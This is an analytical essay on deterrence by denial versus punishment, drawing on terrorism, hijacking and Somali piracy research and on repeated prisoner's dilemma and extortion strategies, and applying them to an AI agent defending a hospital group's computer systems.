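Protecting one system can send the attacker to another. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model by Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson in which the attacker sees the defences but the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. In this model, protecting a target too well can increase the defender's expected loss. Suppose a successful attack would do 20 in damage to the booking system or 100 to the records, and half of attacks on the records succeed. If only 5 per cent of attacks on the booking system succeed, and only 5 per cent of attackers therefore choose it while the rest attack the records, the average loss is about 48. If weaker protection let 30 per cent of attacks on the booking system succeed and drew 30 per cent of attackers to it, the average loss would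 fall to about 37.

Such shifts lead separate defenders to spend too much in total. If each hospital has its own security budget, it gains by diverting attackers to its neighbours, and the neighbours respond in kind. One agent acting for the whole group avoids this overspending. Bier notes that the opposite problem arises with computer viruses. Protecting one network also protects those connected to it, so each owner is tempted to rely on the others and spend too little.

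Deflection also makes it futile to harden many similar targets. In the earlier example, protecting a clinic costs 10 and saves 40 if that clinic is attacked. With 20 equally likely targets, protecting one saves only 2 on average. Bier concludes that a defender should concentrate on a few targets that stand out and otherwise try to make any attack less worthwhile, for instance by threatening retaliation or offering aid to those who refrain. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, adds border defence and intelligence work, forms of denial that avoid the problem because they protect every site at once. Offline backups shared by all the clinics protect the hospital group in the same way.

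It is uncertain how much attackers shift to other targets when one is hardened. *Testing Deterrence by Denial* (Stein and Levi, 2023) argues from research on crime that denial would not simply push terrorism elsewhere. If this is right, hardening the most important systems is worth more than Bier's model implies.

Bier also finds that the defender usually gains by making its defences public, since protection that nobody knows about cannot change an attacker's choice. The agent should still be careful about revealing details. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, a defender knows which site is weak, and spending more on that site reduces the damage of an attack but may also reveal the weakness. Bier's model also leaves out some hackers who enjoy breaking into the most secure system they can find. For them, advertised security raises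 B, so the agent has a reason to announce that it has tested backups but not to boast that nobody can break in.

### Where denial and punishment overlap

The calculations so far treat each measure as either denial or punishment, but many measures are both. Nakao acknowledges that some weapons, such as cruise missiles and multi-role fighters, can serve either purpose. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) argues that forces meant for denial must be able to inflict substantial pain on an invader while defending. An invader who loses 50,000 soldiers in a failed attack has also been punished.

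Trager and Zagorcheva have trouble classifying threats against preparations for an attack. If a state threatens to raid any group that starts buying explosives, the raid would mainly reduce the group's chance of later success, which resembles denial. They still call the threat punishment, because the state has to convince the group that it would really order the raid. But their definition of denial includes convincing terrorists that the state will not make concessions. By that definition, a hospital group's refusal to pay ransoms is denial, since it makes the attacker less likely to get what it wants.

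Detailed records of who did what on the network have the same double role. They help the agent notice an intruder early, which lowers p, and they help the police identify the intruder, which raises q. If they cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 and raise the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.5, the value of the attack falls from −2 to −8 for the criminal with B = 10, and from 43 to 19 for the attacker with B = 100. Counting only denial or only punishment would undervalue the records. To avoid this, the agent can estimate how each measure changes every term in the attacker's calculation, as well as the damage if the attack goes ahead.

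Even when a measure does both jobs, they differ in practice. A threat of punishment has to be credible, although someone must decide after the harm to commit more resources to hurting the attacker. Defences already in place require no such decision. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, expects that fast, automated retaliation may make a threat more believable. But if nobody can stop the retaliation in time, an adversary has less reason to trust that compliance will prevent it. An agent that automatically isolates a compromised server avoids this problem, because isolating the server does no harm to an adversary who stays out. Lonergan leaves the question of when denial or punishment works better with AI to future research.

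## What happened when states tried denial and punishment

Governments have used both denial and punishment against hijackers, bombers and pirates. Their experience can help check these calculations, though the evidence is thin despite decades of effort. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism but found only seven that evaluated a counterterrorism programme with even moderate rigour. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of their review, some measures showed no sign of reducing terrorism, and some may have increased it.

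### Metal detectors and the attacks that replaced hijackings

In early 1973, American airports began checking passengers with metal detectors and stationing police at the checkpoints. Over the next four years there were 11 hijackings. The economist William Landes estimated that without these measures there would have been between 41 and 67 more.

Enders and Sandler (1993) examined whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical method that allows a change in one kind of attack to affect the others. After the detectors arrived, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes this as a one-for-one switch that left the number of incidents unchanged.

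CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports pooled results from five studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The combined change was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two effects cancelled out. The studies also overlap, since four of the five used data from the same two decades.

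The number of incidents is a poor measure of harm. If terrorists replace six hijackings of 100 passengers each with seven kidnappings of one person each, incidents rise but hostages fall from 600 to 7. But assassinations may kill more people than hijackings that end in negotiation.

Displacement can be a partial success for the defender. Some analysts think al-Qaida bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings in the Middle East were better protected. If so, that protection reduced what the attackers could gain, which is why Trager and Zagorcheva favour hardening targets. But the bombings killed more than 200 people, most of them Kenyans. A defender that counts only its own losses will overestimate what its defences achieve. The hospital agent would make this mistake if it protected the patient records and then counted only attacks on the records.

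In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) tested whether each policy lengthened the time until the next hijacking attempt, and separated terrorists from other hijackers. They used data on 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003, with detailed information on 828 from before 1986. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints lengthened the time between attempts. Hijackers also diverted fewer planes to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime, which suggests that the threat of punishment worked. But three policies began within two months of each other in early 1973, so the researchers could not separate their effects.

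None of these policies had a significant effect on terrorist hijackings. This is hard to reconcile with the displacement findings, because someone who only wanted to reach Cuba would not have turned to assassination when airports became more secure. If the detectors stopped only such people, the rise in other attacks must have had another cause. The lack of a significant effect may also be due to the small sample, since terrorists carried out only five of the hijackings that began in the United States.

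Dugan and her co-authors cite a study by Robert Holden, who found that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States from 1968 to 1972 led to about two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days. If each success leads to two attempts and a share p of attempts succeeds, one success eventually leads to 2/(1 − 2p) attempts on average, if p is below one half. That is 10 attempts if 40 per cent succeed, but only 2.5 if 10 per cent do. Denial may therefore prevent imitation as well as the original attack.

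### Barriers, arrests and interception

Israel began building a barrier in and around the West Bank in 2002, and suicide bombings fell steeply over the next few years. But the army also reoccupied Palestinian cities in 2002 and arrested thousands of people, and the main Palestinian groups agreed to a truce in 2005. The fall in bombings therefore cannot show how much the barrier contributed.

Car theft allows a better test. In *Border Walls and Smuggling Spillovers* (2019), Getmansky, Grossman and Wright compared Israeli towns behind the first stretches of the barrier with towns it had not yet reached. Thefts fell sharply in the protected towns and rose by a similar amount in the others. The drop was larger where the barrier forced smugglers to take a longer route. Car thieves want money and can easily choose another town, so terrorists may respond differently.

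Israel's Iron Dome system, in use since 2011, shoots down rockets in flight. The Israeli military reports that the system destroys about 90 per cent of those it tries to intercept. Armed groups in Gaza still fired about 4,500 rockets in 50 days in 2014 and more than 4,300 in 11 days in 2021. Interception therefore seems to have saved lives without discouraging attacks, although nobody knows how many rockets the groups would have fired if more had got through.

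### Killing leaders, demolishing houses and bombing sponsors

Two large studies disagree about what happens when a state kills or captures a terrorist leader. *When Heads Roll* (Jordan, 2009) examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 and concluded that losing a leader rarely destroyed a group that was old, large or religious. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) followed 207 groups from 1970 to 2008 and found that those that lost a leader ended sooner, especially if they were young. Jordan asked whether a group collapsed within two years, while Price looked at its whole lifetime, so only Price would count a slow decline as a success. Both studies are limited because states choose whom to target and may find it easiest to catch the leaders of groups already in decline.

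Even a clear fall in attacks after a killing would not show that it had deterred anyone, because attacks could fall simply because the group had lost a person with skills and contacts. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, notes that a state's action may look the same to an outside observer whether the state wants to discourage one kind of attack or persuade a group to give up terrorism altogether.

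Killings can also increase recruitment. Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) studied suicide bombings in Israel from 2001 to 2003, using a model in which the rate of attacks depends on how many people are available to carry them out. Their estimates suggest that killing suspects attracted enough recruits to raise the rate of bombings, and that preventive arrests did more to lower it. The study's main weakness is that nobody can observe the number of available attackers, so the researchers had to infer it from the attacks.

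Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) found that the effect of house demolitions depended on why the Israeli army destroyed the houses. They compared Palestinian districts from month to month during the second uprising, which began in 2000. When the army destroyed the homes of suicide bombers and others involved in attacks, fewer bombers came from the district over the following month. When it destroyed houses because of their location, regardless of what the owners had done, more bombers came. Families could not have prevented these location-based demolitions by staying out of the conflict, so the demolitions gave them no reason to stay out. But the army chose when and where to demolish houses, so changes in the conflict may explain part of the result. Even the demolitions that seemed to reduce attacks punished relatives for what someone else had done.

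Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four American policies: metal detectors, embassy security, tougher laws and the 1986 air raid on Libya. They judged metal detectors the most successful. Attacks on American and British targets rose for a time after the raid. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A court later convicted a Libyan intelligence officer. The raid may have discouraged other attacks, but it did not reliably deter Libya.

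### Putting a group's aims at risk

Trager and Zagorcheva proposed threatening a committed group's cause. Their main test case was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Philippine army overran the group's main camp in 2000, but the group kept fighting. It had let foreign militants train in its camps, including members of the Southeast Asian network Jemaah Islamiah.

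After September 2001, the United States threatened to list the MILF as a foreign terrorist organisation, which would have restricted its fund-raising. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's area would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. Washington had little stake in the MILF's demands for self-rule, and the Philippine government was willing to grant many of them, so the group had something to lose by helping al-Qaida. In November 2002 it promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about kidnapping gangs, including information on some of its own former members.

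Trager and Zagorcheva contrast this with the use of force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that made its money mainly from kidnapping. From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation against the group. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of the leaders survived. Two of the three hostages the troops were trying to free died, and the group moved to another island, where it carried out more bombings.

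The comparison is suggestive, but the groups differed in more than how governments treated them. The MILF had a political programme to negotiate over, whereas Abu Sayyaf mostly wanted ransoms. Peace talks with the MILF had also begun before 2001, so Trager and Zagorcheva only speculate that the threats helped those talks. They place more weight on the change in the MILF's relations with al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, but much of the evidence for that change is statements by officials and the MILF, who both had reasons to describe it favourably.

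Later events partly support both sides. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014 and went on to lead a new autonomous region. But a faction that rejected the talks had broken away. In January 2015, police commandos tracked a bomb-maker linked to Jemaah Islamiah to an area where both the faction and the MILF operated. Forty-four commandos died in the raid.

The proposal works only with concessions that the state can withdraw. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that releasing prisoners usually gives a state no leverage over a group afterwards, because the group's fighters do not fear capture. In the case of the intruder who objects to animal research, the hospitals could not take back a public statement about the animals, but they could allow regular visits by outside inspectors and suspend them if the attacks resumed. Other activists might then attack to win concessions of their own, so the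 agent would have to explain why this case was different.

A defender with few resources can also set adversaries against each other. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a state that cannot punish two groups at once threaten whichever proves more dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be slightly less violent than the other. Threatening all groups equally can instead unite them against a common enemy. After Western governments froze its foreign assets, the communist New People's Army in the Philippines announced that it would join forces with the MILF.

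### Hosts, financiers and public support

A state can also try to deter an adversary by threatening someone the adversary depends on. Sin calls this indirect deterrence and gives the example of the United States telling Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Iran has territory and a government to lose, and it has influence over Hezbollah. The method fails if the sponsor has less control over the group than the threatening state thinks, and it punishes the wrong party if the group acted alone.

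Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, argues that Washington should tell governments that sponsor terrorism that it will remove them from power. Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, thinks that frequent talk of regime change weakened American deterrence. A ruler who expects an invasion whatever he does has no reason to hold back. Like Fisher, Knopf favours threatening regimes with overthrow, but only for crossing a specific line, such as using weapons of mass destruction.

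Fisher's wider objection is that the threats most likely to frighten committed terrorists, such as killing their relatives, would violate American values. Adversaries know this, so they do not believe such threats. A hospital group has the same problem, because nobody would believe that it would authorise its agent to harm an attacker's family.

Financiers have property to lose, and Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state should spend more on catching them than a single case seems to justify. If catching one financier costs 30 units and prevents 10 units of future harm by that person, it is worthwhile only if deterring others prevents at least 20 more. Governments often do less than this. After the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible, and the United States was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of preventing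 his release.

Ransomware gangs have similar supporters. They rent servers from hosting companies and turn cryptocurrency into cash through exchanges, and some of these businesses have offices, licences and honest customers. The hospital agent could report these businesses to the police and regulators even if it never learned who the attacker was.

Another approach, which Sin calls deterrence by delegitimization, is to weaken the religious, political or social approval that a group needs. In 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaida's deputy leader, warned the group's commander in Iraq that filmed beheadings were losing Muslim support. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, whose writings had helped justify al-Qaida's violence, published a book rejecting much of it, and Zawahiri wrote a long reply. These episodes show that the group cared about its legitimacy, but not that criticism prevented any attacks.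 Criticism may work only when it comes from someone the supporters respect. An animal-rights campaigner who condemned an attack on a hospital would probably have more influence on the intruder than the hospital group would.

### Somali piracy

Piracy off Somalia is a useful case because most of the attackers wanted ransoms and observers counted both their attempts and their successes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Piracy in the Horn of Africa* reports that in August 2010 pirates held 18 ships and 379 crew members, and that typical ransoms had reached $3.5 million to $4 million per ship. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, published these counts for Somali pirates:

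| Year | Attacks, including attempts | Hijackings | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

Pirates' success rate fell in 2011, a year before the number of attacks did. The Small Arms Survey (2012) attributes the drop partly to naval operations. With a ransom of $3.5 million, an average attempt brought in about $780,000 in 2010 and $410,000 in 2011. Even the lower figure was far more than the cost of a small boat, fuel and ladders, which may be why pirates kept trying.

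**Naval patrols.** The European Union began its naval operation in December 2008, and other navies also sent ships. Attacks stayed frequent for three more years, so the presence of warships alone did not end piracy. Patrols made the Gulf of Aden safer, but pirates moved into the much larger Indian Ocean, using captured vessels as floating bases. The navies later became more aggressive, and in May 2012 EU forces destroyed pirate boats on a Somali beach. In Shephard Media's *IMB warns of complacency over piracy*, the director of the International Maritime Bureau gives navies most of the credit for the decline, followed by better security on board.

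**Armed guards.** Guards became common around 2011, which better fits the timing of the fall in attacks. Levin, who wrote a book on private anti-piracy forces, describes their record of stopping attacks as perfect. That is strong evidence that guards protected the ships that carried them, although owners who hired guards may also have taken other precautions. The Lowy Institute's *Pirates and privateers* (2012) reports that guards repelled nine in ten of the attacks that failed in one recent period. This figure leaves out successful attacks, and some of the attacks that guards repelled might have failed without them.

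The effect of guards on other ships depends on whether pirates can see the guards. Suppose pirates capture 20 per cent of the unguarded ships they attack and none of the guarded ones, and a quarter of ships have guards. If pirates cannot tell which ships have guards, their success rate falls to 15 per cent and every owner benefits. If they can tell, they attack only unguarded ships and still succeed 20 per cent of the time. Do, Ma and Ruiz Ortega (2016), in *Public versus Private Protection against Crime*, allow for spillovers in both directions when they estimate the effects of navies and guards.

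Guards can also harm bystanders. *Privatizing the struggle against Somali piracy* warns that guards could make attacks more violent and endanger civilians. In February 2012, Italian marines protecting a tanker off India shot dead two fishermen after apparently mistaking them for pirates.

Merchant ships began using a patrolled corridor through the Gulf of Aden, sailing faster, putting up razor wire and preparing locked rooms where the crew could wait for help. These measures began at about the same time as guards and patrols, so the annual counts cannot show the effect of each.

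**Prosecution** probably contributed least to the decline, at least early on. Jack Lang, the UN's special adviser on piracy, reported in January 2011 that navies were releasing more than nine in ten of the pirates they caught, largely because few countries would put them on trial. If navies caught one crew in five and courts tried one in ten of those, a pirate's chance of facing trial would be 2 per cent.

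Conditions on land also mattered. *The Pirates of Somalia* (Do, Blanc and colleagues, 2013) calls piracy a symptom of the breakdown of Somalia's political system and argues that warships and trials do not address the cause. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, notes that Somali communities and local maritime police closed the places on shore that pirates had operated from.

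Piracy then returned. In January 2026, the International Chamber of Commerce's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026) described the Somali threat as contained by naval presence. In late April, pirates seized the tanker Honour 25 and the cargo ship Sward. The Institute for Security Studies reports that both were sailing unusually close to the Somali coast without armed guards. Shipping Australia (2026) reports that Somali pirates took 94 per cent of the 67 crew members taken hostage worldwide in the first half of the year. By mid-October, the EU naval force's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* (EUNAVFOR, 2026) listed four ship hijackings as closed and one as open.

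These hijackings suggest that guards and safer routes had helped prevent earlier ones, though two ships are a small sample. Naval forces can still help after a hijacking. EUNAVFOR's *ATALANTA Liberates Iranian-Flagged Vessel Hijacked off the Coast of Somalia* describes how pirates abandoned an Iranian fishing vessel in April under pressure from EU ships and aircraft.

### Why a quiet period proves little

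A year without attacks may mean that deterrence worked, that nobody wanted to attack, or that someone is preparing. Suppose the hospital agent thinks there is an even chance that a new defence has halved the rate of attacks from one a year to one every two years. If attacks come at random, the chance of a quiet year is 61 per cent if the defence works and 37 per cent if it doesn't. After one quiet year, the agent should be only 62 per cent confident that the defence works.

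Trager and Zagorcheva recognise this difficulty. They chose the MILF partly because it had worked with al-Qaida before, so it had probably wanted to do what the threats were meant to prevent. But they also chose it because it had local aims and faced a government willing to negotiate, so it may not resemble other groups.

Another of their cases is a 1996 agreement between Israel and Hezbollah. After an Israeli bombardment drove about 400,000 Lebanese from their homes, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged in the winter of 2005–06 that the agreement had generally limited the conflict. The following summer, Israel and Hezbollah fought a war in which Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets into northern Israel. The ten years of restraint were still valuable, but they had not shown that restraint would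 last.

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is the clearest example of sudden failure. Israel had finished a new barrier around Gaza in 2021, with cameras, remote-controlled guns and underground sensors, and many of its officials believed that Hamas did not want another war. Hamas used drones to disable cameras and guns and broke through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Confidence that Hamas was deterred had made it seem safe to keep fewer soldiers near the border, so the mistake about deterrence also weakened denial.

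Defences that share a weakness can fail together. If three safeguards each fail independently in 10 per cent of attacks, all three fail in about one attack in 1,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that an attacker can disable the network all three rely on, they all fail in about one attack in 20. The hospital agent should therefore keep some backups that do not depend on its own network, and not relax other protections just because the past few months have been quiet.

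Sceptics can also read too much into such disasters. A list of famous failures does not show how often deterrence fails, because attacks that deterrence prevented leave little trace.

### What carries over to AI agents

The findings on displacement probably apply even more strongly to AI agents. Hijackers took weeks to imitate a success, and pirates needed time to find ships and crews for longer voyages. An automated attacker that meets a locked system can try the next one within seconds. The hospital agent would have little time to notice that attacks had moved, so it needs to protect the likely next targets in advance. It should also avoid harmful automatic retaliation, since a fast response could hit the wrong machine, much as the marines shot the fishermen by mistake.

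Some of the methods states have used work less well against programs that can be copied. Arrests and killings can reduce attacks because skilled people are hard to replace, but an attacker who loses one copy of a program can start another. Punishing the program achieves little unless the punishment affects its owner or something it needs, such as computing power or money. Pressure on suppliers may therefore matter more than it does with human groups. Copying also helps defenders, because the agent can install a fix at every clinic in an afternoon, while governments took years to fortify their embassies. But if every clinic runs the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere.

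Governments have struggled to convince adversaries that complying will keep them safe, and transparent code could help with this. The hospital group could let a trusted outsider inspect the rules for when its agent reports or blocks someone. But an attacker may doubt that the agent runs the code the inspector saw, and a human attacker has no code to offer for inspection in return.

An agent can also run experiments that were impractical for governments. It could install a new defence at ten randomly chosen clinics and leave ten others unchanged for a month. But comparing only the two groups could mislead it, because the defence may shift attacks to the unprotected clinics. Suppose each group normally suffers 10 attacks a month, and the defence moves 5 from the protected clinics to the others. The protected clinics then suffer 5 attacks and the others 15, which makes the defence look very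 effective even though the total is still 20. To detect this, the agent has to compare the total with earlier months, or protect different shares of the clinics in different regions and see whether attacks fall across a whole region.

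## Punishing without starting a cycle of retaliation

An agent that retaliates, as the United States did when it bombed Libya in 1986, risks starting a cycle in which each side responds to the other's last attack. But if it never retaliates, it encourages others to exploit it. Game theorists study this problem using games that the same two players play many times.

The hospital group, for example, deals with its software supplier every month. The supplier can cooperate by fixing faults promptly or defect by neglecting them, and the group can cooperate by paying promptly or defect by paying late. Suppose each side gets 3 points in a month when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gets more that month by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than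 if both defect.

### Protective withdrawal and punishment

Suppose the supplier neglects faults every month, whatever the group does. Over ten months, an agent that always pays promptly earns 0 and the supplier earns 50. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first month and then copies the supplier's previous move. It earns 0 in the first month and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, and the supplier earns 14.

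The late payments are protective withdrawal, although they look like retaliation. The agent stops cooperating because cooperation is losing it money, and it would be right to stop even if the supplier never changed. Punishment means accepting a loss now to change what the opponent does later. Suppose that from the second month the agent also files a monthly complaint, which costs it 1 and the supplier 3. It then gains nothing in those nine months and ends with 0, the same as the agent that always paid. A complaint is worth making only if it might change what the supplier does. If one complaint could restore cooperation for the next ten months, worth an extra 2 a month, it would need more than a 5 per cent chance of success to justify its cost.

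The agent can distinguish protection from punishment by asking whether it would take a step even if it knew the opponent would never change. It would still cut off an intruder's access, but it would not pay for a lawsuit whose only purpose was to deter the intruder. It can take protective steps quickly and on weak evidence, provided it can reverse them. Before it punishes, it needs better evidence of who was responsible and some reason to expect the opponent to change its behavior in response.

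The same action can protect in one relationship and punish in another. If a supplier has cooperated for years and neglects one fault, paying it late is a punishment that risks many months of good service to discourage another lapse.

### What mistakes do to retaliation

Mistakes happen even between well-meaning partners. If a bank holds up the group's payment, the supplier sees only that the money is late. Suppose each move has a 1 per cent chance of coming out as its opposite, and both sides use grim trigger, which means retaliating permanently after the other's first defection. Their chance of cooperating for 100 rounds without a breakdown is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Half of such pairs break down within 35 rounds.

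Under tit-for-tat, one mistake makes the two sides take turns retaliating. If the group's payment is late by accident in March, the supplier neglects faults in April, while the group pays promptly because the supplier behaved well in March. In May the group pays late and the supplier attends to faults, and they keep alternating. Each side averages 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. In the long run, however rare mistakes are, the two sides spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25, the same as if each chose its moves by tossing a coin.

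Several variants of tit-for-tat avoid cycles of retaliation. A player using generous tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random, while one using tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. A player using contrite tit-for-tat accepts retaliation for their own accidental defection and keeps cooperating. The table compares these rules and assumes no mistakes in the games against a constant defector.

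| Rule | Total over ten rounds against a constant defector | Long-run average per round when both players use the rule, with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 2.99 |
| Permanent retaliation | 9 | 1.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, overlooking 30% of defections | 6.3 | 2.97 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 8 | 2.99 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 9 | 2.98 |

Each variant has a weakness. An opponent who defects once against generous tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next if the agent retaliates. If the agent overlooks a share g of defections, the average loss is 3(1 − g), so g has to stay below one third for a single defection to be a net loss. Tit-for-two-tats never punishes an opponent who defects every other round, so that opponent averages 4 per round while the agent averages 1.5.

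Contrition works only if the player at fault knows about the mistake. If the supplier's software wrongly records a prompt payment as late, the group has nothing to be contrite about and sees the supplier's response as unprovoked. Comparing records before responding would prevent this. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generous tit-for-tat does very well when the other players have not adapted to mistakes, and that contrite tit-for-tat does even better when they have.

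People seem to adjust to mistakes without being told how. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In the main versions, a computer reversed one move in eight, and players knew when it had reversed their own move but not their partner's. When the benefits of cooperation were large enough to sustain it, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection about two thirds of the time, compared with 42 per cent in a version without errors.

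Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones in those games, and the successful ones did not retaliate after a first defection. But when cooperating cost a player 2 and gave the partner only 3, constant defection was the most common and most profitable strategy. Patience is therefore profitable only when players can gain enough from cooperation. Even in the games that favoured cooperation, between 14 and 23 per cent of players seem to have defected constantly. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful repeat of the study.

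No strategy is best against every opponent. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across different conditions.

### Extortion without an open threat

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a subtler opponent than those considered so far. This opponent, an extorter, cooperates just often enough to make it worthwhile for the victim to cooperate all the time. The extorter only chooses how likely they are to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, and never states a demand.

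In one of Press and Dyson's examples, the extorter gains three times as much as the victim, where each player's gain is their payoff minus the 1 they would get from mutual defection. A single round's departure from this 3-to-1 rule is the extorter's gain minus three times the victim's. When both cooperate, each gains 2, so the departure is 2 − 6 = −4.

| What happened last round | Payoffs (extorter, victim) | Departure from the rule | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
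|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the victim cooperated | 5, 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The extorter sets their probability of cooperating by taking their last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and adding or subtracting 1/26 for each point of departure. Over a long game their rate of cooperation settles down, so these adjustments must average out to zero. The departures are proportional to the adjustments, so they also average out to zero, whatever the victim does. Press and Dyson prove this with matrix algebra and call such strategies "zero-determinant".

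A victim who always cooperates gets 1.91 per round on average, and the extorter gets 3.73. If the victim cooperates at random half the time, the victim gets 1.52 and the extorter gets 2.56. If the victim never cooperates, both get 1. Full cooperation is therefore the victim's best reply, although it brings much less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If the extorter claims χ times the victim's gain, the victim can get at most (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ). This approaches 1 as χ grows, so a greedier extorter gives the victim less reason to cooperate, which limits to some extent how much the extorter can usefully demand.

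Press and Dyson show that the victim cannot break the rule by using a longer memory or rapidly changing strategy. An agent that learns by raising its own score is especially easy to extort. In their simulations with a factor of 5, learners that made small improvements to their own scores ended up with about 1.59 per round, while the extorter got 3.94. A hospital agent trained only to get the best terms it can from each supplier could learn to comply in the same way, without anyone noticing that the terms were unfair.

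Refusing can help if the extorter can change course. Ten rounds of complete refusal reduce the victim's total payoff by about 9 and the extorter's by about 27. If the extorter then switches to fair terms, the victim gains 1.09 more per round than by complying, and recovers the loss in nine rounds. But if the extorter has set the strategy running and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing only hurts both sides. The earlier argument for a policy of refusing ransoms still applies before the game begins, because someone who expects a refusal earns more by cooperating fairly than by attempting extortion.

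Extorters also do badly against each other, since two of them end up defecting and earn 1 each. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that within a single large population, extortion can help cooperation emerge but does not last. Extortion does much better when extorters and victims belong to separate populations, such as gangs and hospitals.

### How people respond to extortion

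*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such strategies on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous, without learning which kind they faced. The generous programs also rewarded cooperation but let the student earn at least as much as the program. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, lists the payoffs as 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, so each point in the game above was worth 10 cents.

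The more extortionate program enforced the same 3-to-1 rule as the example, but reacted twice as strongly. In a long game against a fully compliant student, it could have earned about 37 cents per round, but it earned only 19.2. The generous programs earned about 23.5 cents per round, although their opponents earned more than they did. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against extortion and 67.7 per cent against generosity. During the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all.

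This refusal was punishment in the strict sense, because it cost the students money. Against the more extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less earned 1.1 cents less per round and reduced the program's earnings by 2.9 cents. Hilbe and his co-authors point out that such costly punishment is hard to observe in ordinary experiments between two people, because withholding cooperation from a constant defector is what earns the most.

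More than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions, but fairness may not explain the whole difference. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after a round in which both had defected, while the generous ones opened with cooperation and were sometimes the first to return to it. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program cooperated and 22 per cent otherwise, so copying the program's moves would by itself have produced part of the difference.

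Later experiments suggest that people resist extortion less when resistance seems pointless. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew that they were playing a computer and had much longer to learn. They eventually cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and the extortionate programs earned more. An AI extorter might therefore meet less resistance than a human one, especially if its opponents know it cannot change.

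Human extorters do not always back down either. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that players who stood to win a bonus for outscoring their partners kept extorting despite their partners' costly resistance. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended cooperation.

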